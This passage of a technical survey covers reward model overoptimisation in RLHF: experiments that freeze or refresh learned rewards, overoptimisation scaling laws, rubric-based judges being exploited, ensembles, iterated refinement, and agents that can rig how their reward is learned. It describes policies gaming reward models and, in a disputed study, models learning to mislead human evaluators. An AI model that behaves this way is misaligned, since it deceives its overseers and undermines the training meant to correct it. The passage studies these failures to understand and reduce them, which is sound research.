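where the variances and the covariance are over the responses the policy currently writes. If the errors are unrelated to the true reward, both averages rise. The true reward starts to fall when Cov(e,r) drops below −Var(r), which can happen only if the errors vary more than the true reward does. Late in training this becomes easier. Once most of the policy's responses are good, they differ little in true reward, and differences in error account for more of what r̂ still rewards.

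### Two experiments that froze the reward

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested a fixed reward as one of several variations on their method. They fitted r̂ only to comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, instead of collecting more as the policy improved. They used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. A program labeled the comparisons exactly according to the true score, so labeling errors did not cause the failures that followed.

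The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues explained that the states an agent visits change during training, so a reward fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so r̂ probably captured losing much better than winning. They concluded that human feedback generally has to be interleaved with reinforcement learning.

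A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze a better reward model in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They first trained agents on nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons spread throughout training. Then they took the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This r̂ was trained on both good and bad play, and in most games it matched the true score reasonably well on the first agent's behaviour.

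The new agents never did significantly better than agents whose reward model was still being trained, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. So a reward model that had worked for one agent still contained errors that a second agent could exploit, presumably because the second agent took a different path through the game. When feedback continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw such exploitation only temporarily, most often when the labels were noisy.

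### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward rises and falls as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this gold reward and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised language models against these smaller models, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO.

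Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold reward. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly it runs out. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at a gold reward of 1 when the KL divergence is 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. At a KL divergence of 16 the whole gain is gone, even though the learned reward has kept rising.

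Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They had no theoretical derivation for either formula. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes, and warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

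Direct alignment methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation) train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but they still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for response length, which policies often exploit, did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

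Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. M comparisons mention at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p suit the prompt at hand. The data give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws. The average gain from doing so is at most σ√[2 log(1 + 2pM)]. Separately, a policy limited to a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). Together,

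gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The useful amount of KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on them. The best gold reward reached on new prompts rose roughly in line with √log M, which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. This formula fitted far better than M or √M. But with the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

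### Interleaved feedback or a KL penalty?

There is a rival explanation for the 2017 failures. In Christiano and colleagues' method, nothing penalised the policy for moving far from where it started. Later work on language models usually added such a penalty by training on

r̂ − (1/η) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

On average, the second term is the KL divergence divided by η. On this view, the agents failed because they could move to behaviour that r̂ was never fitted to, and a KL penalty would have made the fixed reward usable.

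The two explanations predict different results. If the missing penalty was the whole problem, a policy trained with the penalty should do about as well on a fixed reward as on a reward updated with fresh comparisons. If interleaving is necessary, fresh comparisons should still help even with the penalty.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) come closest to a direct test in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used a KL penalty throughout and compared a reward fitted only to samples from the original language model with one refitted 19 times with fresh feedback during training. On tasks that asked for a particular style of text, labellers liked the two policies about equally, with splits of 50–50 and 48–52. On summarising Reddit posts, they preferred the policy trained with fresh feedback 71% of the time, and the other policy's summaries were often inaccurate. The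 penalty was therefore enough for the easier style tasks but not for summarisation. The summarisation result is less clear-cut, though, because the models mostly copied sentences and some labellers may have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

The next year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the penalty but collected comparisons in large batches instead of refitting the reward while a policy was training. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size. So feedback does not have to arrive continuously. But the batches included samples from the current policies, so the reward still learned from newer behaviour between one policy and the next. The penalty cannot explain the improvement, because Ziegler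 and colleagues already used it, and Stiennon and colleagues also changed the size of the models and the quality of the labels. When they optimised one reward model much further, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

When Gao and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the gold reward settled earlier, but at any given KL divergence it was the same as without a penalty. They compare the effect to stopping training early, and caution that the result could be sensitive to training settings. The earlier calculation gives the same result for an ideal optimiser, since the penalty only sets the value of η and every value of η gives a point on the same curve.

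*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that tuning the weight of the penalty raised PPO's gold score. Even with the best weight, PPO did worse than a method that refits the reward during training and emphasizes existing comparisons that resemble what the policy now writes. That method also measures KL divergence from a more recent policy, so refitting was not the only difference.

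The KL explanation is also hard to apply to the 2017 experiment because the Atari agents started from random play. A penalty for leaving that policy would have held them close to random play. The penalty helps only when the starting policy is already competent, as with a language model that already writes sensible text.

Feedback does not always have to be interleaved with training. *OPRIDE* (2026) trains agents entirely on stored experience, with 15 people comparing clips chosen from it. It scored 17.8 on Pong, while earlier methods of the same kind scored between 8.5 and 15.3. The agent gathers no new behaviour during training, so there is none for people to judge. Success seems to depend on whether the comparisons cover the behaviour that the policy ends up with. Fresh feedback helps by adding comparisons of the policy's new behaviour, while a KL penalty keeps the policy close to behaviour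 that people have already compared.

### Does a cautious starting policy help?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy trained cautiously on stored comparisons is a poor starting point for further training on a learned reward, even though staying close to familiar behaviour might seem safer. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, with DPO at three levels of conservatism, set by a weight β that holds the policy close to its original version. They then trained each policy further on the average score of three small reward models and checked the resulting policies' answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

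To measure damage, they divide the learned reward and true accuracy by their starting values, then add up the gap between the two over training, counting it only when it is positive. The totals were 31.1 at β = 0.310, 43.0 at β = 1.000 and 145.8 at β = 2.379.

Three conditions cannot establish a trend, because three unrelated numbers will be in increasing order one time in six. The reported significance of p < 0.05 is therefore wrong. The paper also reports no repeat runs that would show how much the totals vary by chance. The second-stage penalty grew with β too, so the experiment does not separate the effects of cautious early training from those of cautious later training.

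The measure is unreliable. For the least conservative policy, the gap fell as low as −3 million. If accuracy was zero at the first check, the formula would divide by about one ten-millionth, and a later accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of that size. The extreme value may therefore reflect an improvement in accuracy, which the total excludes because the gap is negative.

The proposed explanation does not fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes responses less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data. But the three policies had almost the same entropy (0.81 to 0.82), a measure of how varied their output is, and the most conservative policy's responses were closer to that data. A derivation in an appendix, meant to prove that conservatism lowers entropy, leads to the opposite result. Disagreement among the reward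 models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, which fits the explanation. The idea that a cautious start can backfire is worth testing, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

### Judges that score by written rubrics

Two other 2026 studies provide better evidence that policies still find errors in current reward systems. Both examine language models that score each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Developers use these models as judges for tasks like medical advice, where a program cannot check the answer.

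Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors of known size in the reward. One judge scored the response normally, and a second added 0.5 if the response had an irrelevant feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two task sets, instruction following and health questions, and used one such feature per run.

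The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. Within each set of tasks, exploitation began earlier when the feature had appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. This matches the rate given earlier, Var(e) + Cov(e,r), because training for quality also spreads any overrated feature that tends to accompany quality. The difficulty of producing the feature also mattered. When asked directly, the model could produce the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In the one run where the policy exploited the format, the behaviour spread more slowly.

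On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted feature and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. But in some runs, scores on another general test, also judged by a language model, barely reflected the damage. The planted bonus was large and simple, so the experiment is better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how common it is with ordinary judges.

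Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied errors that judges make naturally, rather than planted ones. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions with one judge and evaluated them with three stronger judges from other model families. With a weak training judge, the learned reward rose a lot, but there was no matching improvement in the other judges' scores. The policy increasingly got credit for meeting only part of a criterion, or for points its response never stated explicitly. A stronger training judge greatly reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

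They also found an error that better judging did not remove. Judges preferred the trained model to the original when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they had no rubric. The trained responses were more complete and mentioned more of the listed items, but they were less accurate, concise and relevant. A stronger judge reduces the part of e that comes from misapplying the rubric, but not the part that comes from what the rubric leaves out.

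### Penalties, ensembles and worst-case scores

In principle, a reward model can be uncertain without selection inflating the learned reward. In their proofs, Aouad and colleagues set r̂ to the expected true reward given all the comparisons. The average learned reward then equals the average true reward for every policy, however strongly it optimises. In the example with random errors, halving every score would achieve this, removing the false half of the gain without changing which response wins. However, the calculation requires a correct account of how rewards and errors are distributed, including rare flaws that nobody has seen yet, so practical remedies are cruder.

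A KL penalty limits this selection. The argument that bounds the gain in true reward at σ√(2K) also applies to the error. If errors under the starting policy are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, at a KL divergence of 8 the average error on chosen behaviour is at most 0.5 × √16 = 2 above its starting level. The limit is much weaker for rare, large errors. In the earlier example, raising the flawed response from 0.1% of the output to 10% takes a KL divergence of only 0.37. The penalty also restricts improvements as much as exploitation, and it does not protect against errors that the starting policy already makes often.

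An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and usually averages the scores. Averaging reduces the models' independent errors but leaves the errors they share. The agents that played endless volleys in Pong learned from such an average, but all the reward models had been fitted to the same early behaviour.

Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score in the ensemble. Unlike taking the lower of two critics' estimates, this can remove errors in r̂ itself, provided the reward models do not all share them. Suppose three reward models score the flawed response from the example, two at 6 and one correctly at −2. Their average is 3.33, slightly above the average of 3.24 for the best of 1,000 ordinary responses, so the flawed response would often still be chosen. Worst-case scoring gives it −2, which rules it out.

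Using the lowest score undervalues good responses when the reward models disagree about them. If three models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest score is 0.42 too low on average. If the standard deviation is 2 for unfamiliar responses, it is 1.69 too low. A developer therefore has to decide how much improvement to give up for protection against reward errors.

The evidence for ensembles is favourable but limited. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as showing that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues state in their title that ensembles "do not eliminate reward hacking". *Pessimism's Paradox* does not test worst-case scoring, because its policies trained on the average score and disagreement between models was only measured.

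Both kinds of ensemble depend on at least one member scoring the case correctly. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons, or built from the same language model, are likely to share many mistakes. If a rubric omits factual accuracy, several judges that follow it will all give high scores to the same inaccurate answer, so even the lowest score will be high.

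## What repeated refinement repairs and what it leaves

If developers fit a learned reward r̂ only once, it is reliable for behaviour like that in its comparisons, but training moves the policy away from that behaviour. Refinement collects comparisons of the policy's current behaviour and refits r̂ to them. If the policy is exploiting an error in r̂, the new data contains many examples of that exploitation, so the refit has a good chance of correcting the error.

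In the earlier example, r̂ overrates a flaw that appears in one response in a thousand. A comparison can reveal the overrating only if exactly one of its two responses has the flaw, which happens in about 2 of every 1,000 comparisons between responses from the starting policy. A policy that picks the best of 1,000 responses shows the flaw 63% of the time, so about 465 of every 1,000 comparisons can reveal the overrating. If the policy shows the flaw 99.9% of the time, only about 2 in 1,000 can, because both responses in almost every pair have the flaw. New feedback is therefore most useful while the policy still produces a mix of flawed and unflawed responses, or when judges compare new responses with old ones.

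For language models, this loop is usually called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, or iterated RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that production systems usually update their preference data and reward models repeatedly rather than training in a single pass.

### Four rounds of refinement

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the most detailed study of this loop. The policy was a 410-million-parameter language model, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model served as the gold reward and labelled all the comparisons. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a new reward model learned from the labelled pairs, and PPO trained a policy on it for 6,000 steps. Nearly every configuration had eight runs.

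After one round, the policy overoptimised so badly that its gold reward fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold reward stayed positive at the same distance after four rounds, however the researchers combined the comparisons. The gap between the learned and gold rewards narrowed with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version. Part of it was not visible in the averages. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two rewards, they found that these drew apart again late in every round, as the policy moved beyond that round's data.

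Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than keeping only the latest 1,000 or drawing 1,000 from across the rounds. Its lead was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Drawing from all rounds was only slightly better than keeping the latest, which suggests that pooling helped mainly by providing more data. By the fourth round, it supplied four times as many comparisons as either alternative.

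Combining reward models from different rounds was less effective than pooling the data from those rounds. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores from every round's model did no better than using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging and worst-case scoring both worked much better and nearly matched pooling by the fourth round.

No amount of pooled data helps if the reward model is too simple to express what judges want. Suppose judges prefer medium-length answers to short or long ones, but r̂ can only rise or fall steadily with length. Comparisons of short and medium answers make r̂ rise with length, so the policy moves to long answers. New comparisons of medium and long answers then make r̂ fall with length, and the policy moves to short ones. If r̂ learns equally from both sets, it becomes flat and gives no guidance. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse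 in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) likewise found in small networks that retraining on the policy's own output was particularly likely to fail when the reward model could not represent the true reward.

### Continuing or restarting the policy

After r̂ is corrected, the policy still has to change. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each new round: the original policy, the policy from the previous round, and a mixture of the previous round's starting and final weights.

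Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold reward that never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The reward data do not explain this, because policies that used the same sampling of comparisons but restarted each time improved with every round. The mixture improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

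Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning the policy's responses had become less varied. A policy learns only from responses it produces. If it almost never writes a good one, a corrected reward has little to reinforce, just as an agent that nearly always stays in B seldom discovers the benefit of moving on. Restarting the policy restores the variety. Also restarting the critic removes the values it learned from the old reward, which relabelling stored data does not do.

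The drawback of restarting is that the policy begins each round from the same point. It benefits from earlier rounds only through the reward model, so it can improve only as much as one round of training allows. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the mixture might match or overtake restarting after more rounds, especially with larger reward models.

### Rewards that fail to train a new agent

Restarting also depends on whether r̂ can train a policy that did not learn alongside it, which an ordinary evaluation does not check. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained an agent and a reward model together in the standard loop, froze the reward model, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Both agents used the same learning algorithm and were compared on the known true reward.

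In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the first agent trained between requests for comparisons. Its total training ranged up to 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. They ran reward learning ten times at each setting, with five new agents for each run. More training between requests raised the first agent's true return but lowered that of the new agents.

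McKinney and colleagues suggest that narrow data caused this. With 8 million steps, nearly all the compared clips showed the robot running well, whereas with 1 million they covered the whole range from bad to good. A reward model trained mostly on comparisons between good runs and slightly better ones has learned little about the clumsy movements that a new agent starts with. The first agent no longer needed that information, because earlier versions of r̂ had already taken it past that stage. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, and in small grid environments, training longer between requests did not make the failures significantly more common.

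A different experiment on a grid shows how errors in the learned reward for rarely visited states can harm training. The grid had two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The first agent mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and a single neural network sometimes gave high rewards to squares there. Some new agents trained on a single network did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When r̂ was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first one.

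Averaging helped because the five networks made different mistakes about the outer room, so a false reward there was less likely to exceed the real reward inside. This benefit didn't show in the first agents' returns, which were about the same with one network or five.

These results show that an agent can have a good policy without a good learned reward, though developers can easily confuse the two. In the A-B-C example, a false reward of 0.2 for staying in B does no harm to an agent that always moves on, and comparisons of that agent's behaviour would never correct the error. But a new agent trained on the same r̂ would learn to stay in B.

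If developers need only the first agent, in the environment where it trained, they can discard the reward model and ignore the problem. The problem matters if they want to reuse r̂ with a better algorithm, a different network or a fresh starting policy. Wolf and colleagues' successful restarts were an easier test than training new agents, as McKinney and colleagues did, because the restarts began from a competent language model and the pooled data included comparisons of that model's own responses.

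### Asking about the behaviour that matters now

Judges' time is limited, so developers must choose which clips to compare. A common method picks clips on which several reward models disagree, because judges' answers about those clips should improve r̂ the most. But this often does little better than choosing at random. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the chosen clips tend to show behaviour that the current policy seldom produces or has stopped producing. The answers may improve r̂ overall but contribute little to what the agent is learning.

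Their method, QPA, makes two main changes to PEBBLE, which relabels its replay buffer after each refit. It chooses the clips to compare at random from only the most recent episodes, ten of them in most tasks. It also takes half of the critic's training samples from those episodes, so that the critic trains more where r̂ is most accurate. In addition, QPA cuts each pair of clips into many shorter pairs with the same label. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward, and each result is the mean of five runs. SURF, the other method in the table, extends PEBBLE by adding labels that the reward model generates.

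| Task (comparisons) | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking (100) | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running (100) | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking (1,000) | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing (10,000) | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door, % success (3,000) | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

QPA had the highest mean of the three preference-based methods in every task tested, although the runs varied a lot. For the four-legged robot, the standard deviation was about 300 for both PEBBLE and QPA. On three tasks, Hu and colleagues changed PEBBLE only by having it choose recent clips, and its performance improved considerably. When they took 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole replay buffer, performance fell.

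They justify the approach with a version of the fixed-policy bound on value errors. If r̂ is wrong by ε on average over the states and actions the policy visits, and the critic's estimates differ from the exact values under r̂ by α on average, then

average value error ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + α

Strictly, the averages must be taken over the long-run distribution of states and actions under the policy. Choosing recent clips is meant to reduce ε, and training the critic on recent experience is meant to reduce α. Errors outside that distribution do not affect the bound, but the bound covers only the current policy, not the next one.

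This advice does not necessarily contradict McKinney and colleagues' finding that narrow data makes a reward fragile, because the two studies measured different things. Hu and colleagues evaluated the agent that trained with the reward, which benefits from detail about its current behaviour. They did not test whether a new agent could learn from the finished r̂, and a reward model fitted to recent clips could well fail that test. In some tasks QPA learned quickly at first and then stalled once the comparisons stopped, as one would expect if the reward was accurate only near the current policy.

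With more feedback throughout training, QPA sometimes learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward. Hu and colleagues suggest that r̂ had come to include information about long-term success. If so, r̂ mixed reward with value. This mixture can speed up learning while feedback keeps correcting r̂, but it can mislead a new long-horizon agent trained on the same r̂.

### Updating the reward model at every step

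Refinement can also run continuously. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a reward model alongside the policy, a language model that learns to solve mathematics problems. At each step, the reward model scores the policy's answers against a reference answer, and the policy trains on those scores with GRPO. The reward model then trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A rule-based checker picks the correct answer from the policy's own output, and an assistant model rewrites it to produce the incorrect one.

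The checker is strict. On a test set, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers. Hong and colleagues therefore use it to choose good examples and use the reward model, which can recognise correct answers in unusual formats, for scoring.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
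| Frozen reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Hong and colleagues report 38.9 for the frozen reward model with Qwen, but the five scores they list average 29.2, so the true drop may be larger. With the frozen reward model, the learned reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 while accuracy collapsed. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. This is strong evidence that updating prevented the collapse. Updating beat the plain checker by only half a point, which could be chance.

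The updates prevented the policy from exploiting the reward model, but the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set of ordinary answers stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7%. A fixed test set is therefore a poor measure of whether refinement is working, because it does not contain the answers that the policy has learned to write.

Cooper's updates bring in new information from the checker. R2M, introduced in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), updates the reward model at every step without new labels. For each prompt, it treats the response with the highest learned reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, then trains the reward model on that pair. It also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors the policy computes as it processes a response. Huang and colleagues found that these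 vectors differ more between preferred and rejected responses than between responses with the same label.

The table gives win rates, in per cent, for policies trained with RLOO. The dialogue model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the summarisation model had 2.8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30.2 | 75.3 |
| Extra training on labelled preferences beforehand | 32.2 | 67.3 |
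| Final layer updated on its own labels | 31.8 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 38.2 | 81.6 |

Without the hidden states, training the reward model on its own labels helped slightly in dialogue and did harm in summarisation. Labels that come from r̂ itself carry this risk because a flawed response that r̂ overrates gets the highest score, becomes the preferred example, and scores even higher after the update. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered R2M's dialogue score to 26.4, so the hidden states helped. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6%. But no part of the method would detect an error that r̂ and the hidden states share.

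### Feedback in words

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a written critique can also explain what was wrong. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how far critiques can reduce the number of judgements needed. An expert scored some of the policy's outputs and wrote a detailed critique of each. A weaker model learned to imitate the expert and provided the reward between rounds of expert feedback. The expert was itself a language model. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5.

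Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements. On a 100-point scale, it raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The percentages below show how much of that gain each method achieved.

| Reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model with a fixed prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Scoring guide rewritten each round | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
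| Weaker model retrained on critiques, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Weaker model retrained on critiques, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Changing the weaker model's weights worked much better than changing its instructions. For research plans, rewriting the scoring guide did no better than leaving the prompt alone. The critiques also mattered. When the weaker model learned only from the expert's scores, with as much data as in the last row, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps of every refit, even though each refit had brought the weaker model's scores back into agreement with the expert's.

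Ye and Benton tracked that agreement by measuring the correlation between the expert's scores and the weaker model's scores for responses to the same prompt. This correlation is closely related to the covariance of r and r̂, which determines how fast the true reward rises during optimisation. It jumped after each refit and then declined as the policy trained. It was only a rough guide, because in some later rounds the expert's score fell while the correlation was still positive. Measuring it accurately also took around a thousand judgements.

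Like Wolf and colleagues, Ye and Benton found overoptimisation hard to reverse. So when they used scoring guides, they checked the policy with 100 expert judgements every 50 steps and refined the reward once the expert's score dropped. They ran each method only once or twice and studied only two tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Errors that every label shares

All these methods bring r̂ closer to the judgement of whoever supplies the labels. Suppose that labellers judge behaviour by r + b, where r is the true reward and b is an error they all make. With enough comparisons and a suitable reward model, r̂ approaches r + b, apart from a constant, so the reward error e approaches b and further rounds don't remove it. If labellers overrate staying in B by 0.2, perhaps because waiting looks careful, every refit reproduces that error. Even if the agent stays in B forever, its reward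 model will agree with every label and its critic will have no TD error.

Most of the experiments above could not have shown this. In the studies by Wolf, McKinney and Hu, the labels came from the same reward that measured success. In Ye and Benton's study, the expert that gave the feedback also graded the results. In all four studies, b was therefore zero by design. They show how well refinement recovers the labeller's judgement, but they don't test how good that judgement is.

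*Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines a case where the labels are biased, because preferred responses more often have an unwanted feature. The first rounds of training spread the feature to almost every response. The researchers then used the best policy to generate four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them. They added the rankings to the old data and trained again from the original model. Over several rounds the feature spread less, but the policy's overall quality also improved less.

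The improvement occurred because the new rankings diluted the older, biased comparisons, not because judges had learned to object to the feature. In most of the new pairs, both responses had the feature, so the rankings contained no information about it. The same thing happens in the opening example when the flaw reaches 99.9%, but here the missing information happened to help, because labels that reflected the feature would have been wrong.

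Shared errors may also grow during training. Refinement assumes that labellers judge the policy's new behaviour about as well as its old behaviour, but a policy that earns reward for convincing them may become harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to decide within a few minutes, typically three to ten, whether a model's answers were correct, before and after training. Wen and colleagues reported that the share of wrong judgements rose in all three of their settings:

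| Task and reward | Wrong judgements before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Models trained on the true reward misled people far less often, which points to the errors in the training reward as the cause.

If these rates held for comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, they would strongly affect a refitted reward. When labellers choose the wrong answer a fraction q of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives the right answer a lead of log[(1 − q)/q]. The lead is 0.79 at 31.3% and 0.17 at 45.7%. At 58.5% it is −0.34, so the refitted reward would score wrong answers above right ones, and more labels of the same kind would only make that result more certain. The study did not retrain a reward model on these judgements.

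Later work casts doubt on the numbers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. For example, they note that the reward in the programming task depended on only the two easiest tests for each problem. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in deployed systems. The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect under ordinary training, which is unknown.

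Replacing people with AI judges changes b without removing it, because a judge model has its own biases. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* and argue that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots. Refitting can correct a shared error only if some of the labels come from a source that does not have it. Cooper's answer checker was such a source, but it is available only for tasks with answers that a program can check.

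## When the agent can influence how its reward is learned

When the reward is refined during training, each version depends on what the agent did under earlier versions. The agent's behaviour determines what judges see, and so which of their mistakes enter r̂. If some behaviour also makes later versions of the reward easier to earn, an agent that maximises its total reward may earn more by influencing how the reward is learned than by doing the task well.

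### The child who asks a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. In the paper's running example, a child who could become a banker or a doctor asks one parent for advice. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function from then on. The banker's reward function, R_B, is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's, R_D, gives 1.

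A history h is the full record of what the agent did and observed, and a reward function here gives one score, R(h), to the whole history. A learning process is a set of probabilities P(R | h) that the agent ends up with reward function R after history h. The value of a policy π is its expected score under whichever reward function it ends up with:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h)

The first sum is over histories and the second is over reward functions. The policy affects the result in two ways, because the history determines both what is scored and which reward function is used to score it.

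Suppose first that the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on what. The right career is then a fact about the world, and asking either parent only reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. In general, a process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where μ ranges over the possible worlds and the probabilities P(R | μ) do not depend on what the agent does. Its actions can change what it finds out about μ, but not which reward is right in μ.

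Now suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose its own reward by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable, meaning that the average reward function the agent ends up with depends on its policy. A process is unriggable if that average is the same for every policy, from any point in the episode onward.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to answer "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of each career is one half, so the process is unriggable. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes a banker if they ask the mother and a doctor if they ask the father. The career depends on whom the child asks and not only on fixed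 facts about that world, so the process is influenceable.

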